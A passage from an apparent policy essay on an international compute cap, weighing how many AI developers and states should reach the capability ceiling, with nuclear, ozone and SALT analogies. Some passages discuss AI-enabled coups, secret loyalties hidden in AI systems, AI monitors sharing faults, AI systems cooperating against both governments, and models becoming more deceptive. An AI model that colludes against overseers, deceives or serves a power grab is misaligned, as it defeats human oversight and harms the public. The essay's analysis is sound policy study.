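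Leaders who are well ahead can also slow down without being overtaken, as in the surgical pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes a version for a world that fails to agree on a global pause, in which the leading companies that take the danger seriously stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasts, perhaps two months or perhaps six. Alexander calls this dangerous and prefers a global pause. Such a lead would be unnecessary under a cap that held, so the lead matters mainly if the cap fails.

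Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that the United States should be well ahead of China, and describes two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic prefers the first because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work instead. It also expects close competition to push companies on both sides to release models with less testing, and believes talks with China about safety would go best if the United States were far ahead.

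The paper's evidence is strongest on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it quotes Chinese executives who complain of shortages. The paper offers much less evidence that a lead would bring the promised benefits. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if its rival gained an overwhelming one. The race models also produce conflicting results on whether close rivals are less careful than distant ones.

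In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger without the United States losing its lead.

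In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also argues that a careful company has the most influence over its rivals when it leads, though he admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

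A common ceiling would undo this policy. If American companies stopped at a fixed level and Chinese companies kept their present speed, even a 24-month American lead would disappear in two years. To preserve the lead, the United States would have to keep denying China chips after both had signed the treaty, or negotiate a lower ceiling for China. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. That could work for sharing information about accidents, but it is hard to imagine China accepting inspectors in its data centres under a treaty designed to keep it behind.

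Anthropic would also profit from the policy. It competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict, and it urges the US government to promote American AI abroad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each of his proposals would benefit it. There is some evidence that Anthropic has motives other than profit. Chhabra (2025), putting the company's case to a US Senate committee, said it had barred sales to majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, which presumably costs it customers. Still, the claim that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months needs support from someone without a commercial interest in them.

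### The case for many

*AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, recommends nearly the opposite. It is a year-by-year story, meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, about how governments could handle superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They then raise a shared ceiling slowly, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and wait until 2040 to build anything smarter.

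The scenario "allows dozens of companies globally to catch up to the frontier". Companies have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but they don't hand over finished models, and customers' conversations stay private. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that catch-up follows from two other rules, because other companies and countries will draw level without further help if the leaders move slowly and publish their methods. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, quotes an example from the scenario's year 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job, and companies and nonprofits worldwide notice at once and start arguing about whether to allow it.

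The scenario's main argument for having many developers is that a single winner could rule everyone else. The fear is that a tiny group, or one person, might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. If dozens of companies sell roughly equivalent models, a company that tries to manipulate an election with its model has to contend with the others' models. Kokotajlo compares AI in the scenario to food with an ingredient label, a regulated product with plenty of substitutes.

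Abuses should also be easier to notice. Outsiders could see which values a company had trained into its models, and researchers elsewhere could recognise a dangerous method before everyone had copied it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, summarises the benefit as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". In the scenario, models from other companies and countries also monitor each model at work and report suspicious behaviour to people. This requires several developers, because models from the same company may share the same faults.

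A violator would also gain less. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the calculation in *Introducing Plan A*. Inspectors would find an estimated 98.5% of AI chips, so a government that hid all the others would have one chip for every 66 that inspectors had found. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the permitted projects would keep improving.

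That benefit would mostly disappear under a low, fixed ceiling. The missing 1.5% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips is 300,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, they could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit for every permitted model, in less than three hours. In the scenario, by contrast, the hidden project has to overtake rivals that are using the other 98.5%. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in *AI 2040* but might gain one under a stricter plan that dismantled the entire chip industry. Having many developers at a fixed ceiling would still help against a violator, since more of them could respond, but it wouldn't make a secret run less rewarding at the start.

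The scenario also spreads AI companies more widely than political power. The United States and China decide how fast the ceiling rises. Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers that follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like their plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

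### Objections to *AI 2040*

Publishing research could make limits on chips ineffective. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Nobody could control who used it once it was public, so the commenter would rather restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances. Kokotajlo's side was open to such restrictions if the political will appeared, but replied that they would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would leave the American and Chinese governments holding the algorithm, each able to use it without the other knowing.

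The authors also argue that companies will do less research on algorithms if they have to give away the results. This seems partly right, but a company can still profit from being a few months ahead, and scientists like to publish. According to a commenter, one of the authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation.

A different commenter doubted that many regulators could do that work, and gave a hypothetical example. India's leading company publishes a vague paper on a new training dataset, which a lenient Indian regulator has approved. Academics suspect that the dataset has made the model smarter. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about European and Brazilian models, opens talks with India. Before the talks make progress, companies in Europe and the United States copy the method. A month later,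 there are signs that it makes models more deceptive, but reversing it would now take a summit. The weakness this example describes is realistic, because everyone can see the problem but nobody in particular has to act. The commenter thinks governments could slow progress by at most a factor of two this way, and trusts them more to control physical objects such as chips.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related complaint that the plan includes no procedure for settling disputes before one superpower destroys the other's data centres. Each would be able to do so under the agreement, a threat that the plan's authors call mutually assured compute destruction. A government would want to know how disputes would be settled before it exposed its economy to its main rival. The plan's authors answered that they would welcome a better procedure, and that openness and mutual vulnerability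 would improve on the present even without one.

Critics also asked why the governments in charge would share power, because for any plan that spreads power there is a similar one in which the people carrying it out keep it. The paper's reply was that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single dictator. That is true only if the other governments have some influence, and observers without a real vote would have little.

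### How a small group could take power

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how people within a state could use AI to stage a coup. They point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers, officials and police, who could refuse to help. AI systems could replace them. The paper identifies three risks: leaders could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that other institutions then adopt, or a few people could have exclusive access to the AI abilities that make a coup possible, such as hacking or military planning.

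Anthropic's argument about authoritarian governments relies on the same mechanism, which also applies to democracies. If one democracy had a commanding lead, trusting its head of government would be much more dangerous than before. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article for Forethought, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence this century and that it reliably obeys the people in charge of it. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because a company would have to overcome its own government.

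Torges admits that these are mostly gut estimates, and they assume a superintelligence that a cap would prevent if it held. They are more useful for comparing routes to concentrated power. Torges puts the risk that an autocracy overtakes the democracies at 2% to 10%, which is a reason to want a democratic lead, but such a lead also brings the risk that a president joins forces with a company. Catching up to a common ceiling is also different from overtaking, because a late entrant that stops at the ceiling has no model stronger than its rivals'.

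In earlier work that bears on the number of firms, Forethought's researchers considered whether the West should merge its leading AI efforts into one project. They expected a merger to end competition among Western companies but thought it might intensify the race with China, and they were unsure whether it would improve security. They tentatively opposed it, mainly because it would concentrate power. When there are several projects, rivals can check each one's claims and offer customers and officials an alternative.

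How much protection rival companies provide depends on how many of them a would-be dictator needs. Suppose a president asks each company for illegal help, and each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing. If the plan requires control of every ceiling-level model in the country, the chance of success is 20% with one company and 0.03% with five. If one willing company is enough, having five companies raises the chance from 20% to 67%. Extra companies therefore help only if those that refuse can act against the plan, for instance by warning the legislature and supplying the army and courts with systems the president doesn't control. A president could also take over all five by law, and then their refusals would not be independent.

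The leading AI companies currently have some protection against one another because none is far ahead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other. She worries about what would happen if AI began to improve itself and one of them pulled far ahead. A cap on training would make such a lead less likely, and catch-up would bring more companies to the same level.

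### Whether more armed states mean less war

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar question for nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz claimed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that a gradual spread would make war less likely. A government can misjudge how a conventional war will go and still survive, he argued, but the damage from nuclear retaliation is obvious to everyone, and even a small arsenal is enough to threaten it. He therefore expected new nuclear states to behave as cautiously as the old ones.

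Scott Sagan replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes and pursue their own interests. Officers may favour a preventive war while a rival is still weak, neglect to protect the arsenal against a first strike, or set up procedures that lead to accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and a faulty alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them in time.

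The historical record hasn't settled the argument between Waltz and Sagan. Nine states now have nuclear weapons and none has used them in war since 1945, which fits Waltz's theory but could also be luck. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. Sagan took this as evidence that nuclear weapons can fail to prevent war, while Waltz emphasized that the fighting had stayed small.

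Waltz's argument applies poorly to AI because it relies on retaliation that is certain and obviously catastrophic, which a ceiling-level model does not provide. A cyberattack may be hard to trace, and a defender can hope to block it. *AI 2040* tries to create an equivalent by letting each side destroy the other's data centres. But experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had begun a dangerous training run, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Kokotajlo also notes that a president cannot use nuclear weapons to win a political struggle at home. Waltz's theory therefore does not address the danger that worries Forethought.

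Sagan's side of the debate applies better to AI, because AI companies are organisations too. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which followed warnings that managers had misread, closely fits the pattern he describes. Kokotajlo thinks control over AI is far worse than control over nuclear weapons, which very rarely go off by themselves. If he is right, the number of organisations matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Neither Sagan nor Waltz can tell us how likely an AI accident is, or whether governments would fight over AI.

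### Three arrangements under one cap

Three possible outcomes show why states and firms should be counted separately. In all three, the ceiling is the same, the cap holds, and a model at the ceiling can do serious harm. The accident figures use the rates invented earlier, which are 1% a year for each developer in the two leading states and 3% a year for each of thirteen late entrants elsewhere.

| | Two states, one developer each | Two states, five developers each | Fifteen states, one developer each |
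|---|---|---|---|
| Developers holding weights | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Governments that must all forbid publication | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Companies a ruler must control for a national monopoly | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Other states at the ceiling if one government falls | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Pairs of states that could fight | 1 | 1 | 105 |
| Yearly chance of a serious accident | 2% | 10% | 34% |

**Misuse** depends on both the number of developers and the number of governments overseeing them. Ten developers have more weights to steal than two, but if the same two governments oversee them all, those governments can still set security rules for everyone and forbid publication. With fifteen governments, only one has to permit publication for everyone to get the model. Even if each independently had a 95% chance of forbidding it, the chance that all fifteen would do so is less than half. *Advanced AI possible futures*,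 by the European think tank CFG, notes that open weights also prevent power from concentrating, provided that society has strong defences against misuse. Publication might therefore be acceptable if the cap keeps models fairly harmless, but not if it allows dangerous ones.

The risk of a **seizure of power** is greatest with two states that have one developer each. A ruler has to win over only one company, nobody else in the country can build a comparable model, and only one foreign government could resist. Having five developers in each state makes a takeover at home harder, but a ruler who succeeds still faces only one foreign state with comparable models. With fifteen states that have one developer each, a coup is more likely to happen somewhere, but much less likely to lead to world domination, because the new dictator would face fourteen other states with equally good models. If each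 government independently had a 5% chance of falling to an AI-enabled coup in a decade, the chance of at least one coup would be 54% with fifteen states and 10% with two.

The two leading governments could also seize power together. Torges lists a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states as a separate route to seizing power, and a treaty that gives two governments a veto over everyone's training runs would make such a deal easier to arrange. Five companies in each country might expose the deal but could not block it. Other states at the ceiling could refuse to go along with it.

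The number of companies has little direct effect on **war**, since only states declare it. Two states form a single dangerous rivalry, while fifteen form 105 pairs, most of which have nothing to fight about. Suppose the original rivals have a 1% chance of war in any year. If each of the other 104 pairs has a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one war in a year is about 2%; if each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 11%. Adding Norway and Brazil would therefore raise the risk much less than adding two neighbours with a disputed border. Late entrants could also form alliances that restrain the superpowers, as Waltz might expect, but the superpowers would still have far more chips for running their models.

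**Loss of control** becomes more likely with each additional developer, and the size of the increase depends on how developers are distributed among states. Ten developers in two states would answer to two regulators, which could gain experience and pass on the lessons of each accident. In the fifteen-state case, many regulators would oversee their country's only developer, often a national champion that the government had paid for and would be reluctant to stop. More developers would provide more independent models to monitor one another. However, Cotra warns that companies train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the AI systems running rival armies might cooperate against both governments. Monitors that shared the same fault would not provide protection, even if they came from different countries.

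On these assumptions, two states with five developers each look better than fifteen states with one each on misuse, war and accidents. They also look better than two national monopolies at preventing a takeover at home. But having more developers than the monopolies raises the risk of misuse and accidents, so the monopolies would be better if AI at the capability ceiling were very dangerous. If the main fear is that one or two governments will dominate the world, adding American and Chinese companies won't help, and only more states can.

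Most countries would have no developer at the ceiling in any of the three cases. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that a frontier controlled by two states leaves other countries strategically exposed, and that middle powers should act together before their dependence deepens. Five competing American suppliers would give a country without its own frontier developer better prices and some choice of product, but little protection if Washington ordered all five to cut it off.

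## What exclusion costs in participation

No state has to sign a compute cap. A government deciding whether to join would compare the value of membership with the value of staying outside, and it would join if

b + s − c > pw − k

Here b is the value of the benefits members receive, s is the extra security membership brings, and c is the cost of complying. For a state outside the agreement, p is the chance of building a strong model alone, w is the value of that model, and k is the cost of sanctions. A rule against catch-up lowers b for every late entrant, but it matters most for those with a high p, so the states most likely to refuse to join are the ones other members most need.

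### When a capable state stays out

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare an equal agreement with an AI race between two rival powers. In their example, each side values the agreement at 1 and winning the race at 1.5, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would want about 0.08 more than an equal agreement gives it. The follower expects only 0.27 from racing. If a concession is worth as much to the leader as it is to the follower, the follower could give up 0.08 and still have 0.92, far more than it expects from racing.

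An unequal agreement is therefore possible in this model, especially if both sides think a race is dangerous. But the model assumes that losing the race is as bad as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. A follower that expects to survive defeat has less to fear from a race and can hold out for better terms.

With many states, an outsider can also gain safety from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties, where an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), Barrett and, separately, Carraro and Siniscalco showed in the early 1990s that typically only two or three countries will join without added incentives. Later research summarised in *Model of an International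 Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) found that more may join when countries' costs and benefits differ. Members of a compute cap can refuse to sell chips to outsiders, which is one advantage over environmental treaties, whose members can't keep outsiders from benefiting from cleaner air.

To see what forbidding catch-up might do, suppose three late entrants would each gain 100 units from having their own ceiling-level model, and outsiders lose 20 units to sanctions. Members gain 10 units from security, net of the burden of complying, and 20 from using other countries' models. If members may also train up to the ceiling, legal access to chips raises the three entrants' chances of success to 90%, 50% and 10%, and those that fail can still use other countries' models.

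| Late entrant | Chance of success alone | Staying outside | Joining without the right to train | Joining with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 60% | 40 | 30 | 102 |
| Middling | 20% | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Weak | 5% | −15 | 30 | 38 |

If the treaty forbids catch-up, the two weaker states join anyway, but the capable one stays out and has a 60% chance of becoming a developer that nobody inspects. If the treaty allows catch-up, all three join and add an average of 1.5 declared developers, which inspectors can monitor. Allowing catch-up is safer only if an unmonitored developer is more than 2.5 times as dangerous as a monitored one. That seems likely under a low ceiling, since the outsider could train far above it. It is less clear when the permitted models are already very dangerous.

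Members could also bring in the capable state by raising the cost of sanctions above 30, or by adding more than 10 units to the benefits they offer. They could give that state alone the right to train. But other governments would then learn that they can win privileges by coming close to building a model without permission.

One refusal to join can lead to others if membership becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an online essay with a simple model of developers' choices, makes this assumption. With its illustrative numbers, a developer gains by joining only when coverage exceeds 36%.

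A capable outsider also gives existing members a reason to leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what might make a member invoke a withdrawal clause. In the scenario Finke finds most representative, a non-signatory that was once far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, which would let them stay ahead.

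MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. This protects the remaining members but makes joining riskier for a state that already has many chips.

### How the nuclear bargain held

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 counted as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

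The ban on new nuclear states has held fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. Alliances deserve some credit too. West Germany and Japan could more easily do without a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

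The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop a few determined and capable states from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three built bombs. North Korea signed, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep weapons it denied to everyone else.

Exporters only partly kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. After India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, they restricted sales of equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Many treaty members could then buy power stations but not the equipment to make their own fuel. In 2008 the same exporters exempted India from their usual conditions, which let it buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons might well have wondered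 what they had gained by signing.

The nuclear powers did least about disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the five recognised powers has given up its arsenal. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

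The NPT shows that nearly every country may accept a permanent division into two classes. But fewer refusals would probably be enough to defeat a compute cap. The world has lived with four nuclear states outside the treaty, whereas Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by an outsider as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. AI also has far more civilian uses than a bomb, so an excluded country would lose more in peacetime. Countries would also find it harder to believe a promise to end the inequality someday, given the nuclear powers' record on disarmament.

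### Why paying for substitutes worked for ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years to comply. During that time they could increase their use up to 0.3 kilograms per person a year, which in effect gave them a temporary right to catch up.

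The grace period wasn't enough to get China or India to join. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Countries outside the agreement also faced a ban on trading the chemicals with members. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and the world has stopped making nearly all the chemicals it first covered.

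Money worked because there were substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and switching made no country weaker than its neighbours. A government that wants AI for its armed forces has no such substitute, because the model's value lies in matching or beating what its rivals have. A fund might still attract countries that mainly want AI for hospitals and schools, since someone else's model could do the same job.

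The grace period would also be riskier for AI than it was for ozone. Ozone damage builds up with each tonne released and stops growing when factories close. When some factories in eastern China went back to making a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected the emissions in air samples, and emissions fell again after the government acted. Ten extra years of training could leave behind dozens of dangerous models.

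### MIRI's inducements and pressures

Under MIRI's draft, only members could buy AI chips, and Scher and colleagues describe this as a positive incentive to join. Outsiders might still rent monitored computing from members, but the draft's commentary suggests that members could cut off that access too.

MIRI proposed more incentives in a November 2025 post about countries that refuse to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Wealthier members would share costs with poorer ones and give them technical help, and the founders would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials. If an outsider moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying its hardware.

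According to the post, even a harmless country outside the agreement needs expensive monitoring. Researchers could move there, members could use it to hide forbidden work, and its companies could undercut firms that had to follow the rules. Those firms would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement.

Denying chips should work well against a country that has few. MIRI notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would gradually lose value. But that would take time, and a state that already owned 10,000 chips could do a great deal in the meantime. The plan also relies on the United States and China both joining, along with the countries that supply chips. If a ban on catch-up kept China out, the coalition would lose the member it most needed to help put pressure on other countries.

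MIRI argues that governments would join out of fear. *The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) compares the plan to a defensive military alliance, in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat, and considers this a better comparison in some respects than non-proliferation. Finke similarly believes that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they thought nuclear war was a real danger. A government equally worried about superintelligence might sign even if it had to stay behind. But a late entrant could share that fear and still suspect the leaders of using it to preserve their lead.

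### Certified regulation in exchange for chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT rule that members may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. An international AI agency would check whether a country adequately regulated its most advanced AI. Countries that passed could import large quantities of the best chips, and those that failed could try again after improving their rules.

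The scheme would apply to very few products. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Only a handful of countries make these chips or the equipment used to produce them, so the scheme could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each would have a reason to take part, because it would want to stop other countries from attracting AI companies with lax rules.

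The scheme would appeal to late entrants because their access to chips would depend on how they regulated AI rather than on how advanced they already were. Belfield admits that it could still look like the NPT's unfair division, and that big chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Countries without a capable regulator would fail certification however willing they were. Belfield also expects that the agency would probably not include China at first, although the agreement would at least give China a way to escape the current export controls.

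Belfield's scheme would be less effective under a fixed compute cap. It relies on companies needing to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, so nobody can stockpile enough to ignore a ban. If the largest permitted training run stopped growing, old chips could still complete it, though more slowly and with more electricity. A country could buy the chips it needed while it was certified, then neglect its rules until they wore out.

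### What SALT suggests about China

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, an online post, argues that China would accept a gradual slowdown more readily than a halt. Companies would first delay their next frontier release by two weeks, then lengthen the minimum interval by two weeks at a time, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. A Chinese company three to six months behind would lose little from the delay, particularly if the agreement let it keep catching up. The post compares this to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which it says the Soviets preferred a freeze that locked in a small American advantage to a race they might lose badly.

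The Soviet Union did not accept a general freeze while it was behind. The United States proposed talks in 1966, but the Soviet Union did not commit until 1968, when it was close to equality in numbers, according to *SALT Treaties*. During the negotiations, its land-based long-range missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to a State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, reports that the 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 of these missiles and the United States 1,054.

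The United States did keep a technological advantage, with more warheads, more accurate missiles, and missiles that could each strike several targets. But the agreement did not limit such improvements, so the Soviets could catch up in these too. The real history therefore supports the post's broader claim that a follower is more willing to accept limits when it can still catch up. It also suggests that China might want near-equality before accepting limits.

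*Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, argues that a credible conversation about controlling AI won't be possible until China has comparable models. American and Chinese officials have talked since then but have announced no limits on training, so the prediction remains open.

Waiting for equality can be harmful because technology advances in the meantime. The SALT talks started about a year late, and during the delay the United States successfully tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The first SALT agreement did not restrict these missiles from carrying multiple warheads, and the number of warheads kept growing. A compute cap that allows catch-up could avoid the wait, because China could sign while behind and reach the leaders' permitted level later.

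Chinese officials may not find the Soviet example reassuring. In QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing that nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis had taken over a decade, and being told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Four offers to late entrants

Late entrants want different things, and members can offer them options between exclusion and full equality. The offers below are ordered by how much they spread frontier AI, from least to most.

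| Offer | What spreads | What the late entrant still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Use of other countries' models | Access for its companies, officials and public | The supplier's permission, every day |
| Local computing capacity to run them | Access and chips, and possibly weights | New models, updates and replacement chips |
| A share in a joint project | Votes, income and expertise | The host country and the other partners |
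| The right to train up to the ceiling | Chips, skilled staff, weights and the ability to make more | Chip imports and approval of its runs |

**Using other countries' models** adds no developers and no holders of weights. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could give allies monitored access to unreleased models if they took steps at home to stop dangerous AI from spreading. China Books Review proposes a more limited version for China, in which Anthropic's engineers would use Claude Mythos Preview to check the code of selected Chinese firms in return for Chinese restraint.

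The supplier's government can end such access at any time, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. If the capable state in the earlier example expected a 50% chance of being cut off, access would be worth 10 units to it instead of 20. Members would then have to add more than 20 units to persuade it to join, twice as much as before.

**Local computing capacity** means that a country runs a foreign model in its own data centre. Its data can stay in the country, and the supplier can't switch off the service as easily. The model's owner might give the country the weights, which would add another party that could lose or copy them, or the owner might keep them sealed inside secure hardware.

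The chips are a risk even if the weights stay sealed. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips installed to run models could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting such chips with slow cables, since training currently needs much faster links between chips than running a model does. Slow cables would make the offer safer, but they would need regular inspection.

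**A share in a joint project** gives a late entrant some say over the model as well as use of it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that an international project would limit any single country's power more than a purely American government project would, and would be more likely to include a formal agreement on sharing benefits. Each partner's influence would depend on how the project was run.

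A partner in an AI project could be refused the model it had helped pay for, or leave with enough knowledge to build its own. Similar things have happened in uranium enrichment. In the 1970s, Iran bought an indirect share of about 10% in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Around the same time, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home for Pakistan's bomb programme.

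**The right to train up to the ceiling** adds another developer and the risks that come with it, but it also comes closest to what some late entrants want. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that some supporters of benefit sharing want more countries to have their own AI capabilities and a say in how the technology develops. Countries with this right would still depend on others, because the United States or China could block a training run under MIRI's draft, and few countries could replace their chips without imports. A promise to approve any run that met published safety rules would make the offer more valuable without raising the ceiling.

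The capable state in the example needed only a little more than 10 extra units to join, far less than the right to train was worth to it. Local computing or a share in a joint project might have been enough, without necessarily creating another developer. A government that insists on equal status, as the Soviet Union did in 1968, would probably accept only the right to train. Many smaller countries could not afford to use that right and might prefer a data centre.

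## Limiting the number of licensed developers

A compute cap limits the size of each training run, but anyone with enough chips and money can train at the ceiling. With the prices and budgets assumed earlier, ten organisations could train at a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP at first, and twenty could after four years. A licence limit adds a maximum number of developers allowed to train near the ceiling. If the maximum were eight and each developer had a 1% yearly chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident would stay at about 8% a year, compared with 18% for twenty developers.

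The rule also needs a trigger, the amount of training compute above which a developer must hold a licence. Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and the trigger is 10^25. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an unlicensed run just below the trigger will match the first year's best model after about two years. Governments would then have to either keep lowering the trigger, and so refuse more applicants every year, or restrict research into efficiency, as MIRI proposes. Otherwise, a licence limit only delays the spread of the first ceiling-level models.

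### Four ways to keep the field small

| Instrument | What the rule fixes | What determines the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence limit | The maximum number of developers | The rule itself |
| Safety standard | What each developer must prove | How many can meet the standard |
| Total-compute cap | The operations all holders may use in a year | How the holders divide the total |
| Joint project | One organisation with the sole right to train | The rule itself |

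*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed safety standard based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A firm planning a run above some large threshold would need a regulator's authorisation before training. During training, the firm and the regulator would agree on requirements for the model and experiments to test them, and the firm could deploy the model only after it passed. Any number of developers could operate if they met the standard, but a demanding standard may leave very few. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets, although no law limits the number of manufacturers.

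The effect of a cap on total compute is harder to predict. Suppose all licence holders together may use 10^27 FLOP a year for training, ten times the ceiling on a single run. Eight holders with equal shares would have 1.25 × 10^26 each, enough for one full run and some experiments. Forty holders would have 2.5 × 10^25 each, and none could reach the ceiling alone. But if they could trade shares, ten of them could reach it each year, and all forty could have trained a ceiling-level model within four years. The cap limits how many such runs happen in a year, but it doesn't limit how many organisations eventually have the weights of a ceiling-level model.

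A limit on total compute would slow algorithmic progress, because it covers the experiments that a limit on single runs does not restrict. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggested in September either a similar limit, on the compute that companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. He now prefers the second, because it rewards safer models instead of just slowing companies down. Blocking models would also be easier for inspectors to enforce, since they wouldn't have to distinguish research from the other work a company does on the same chips.

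### How a licence limit could work

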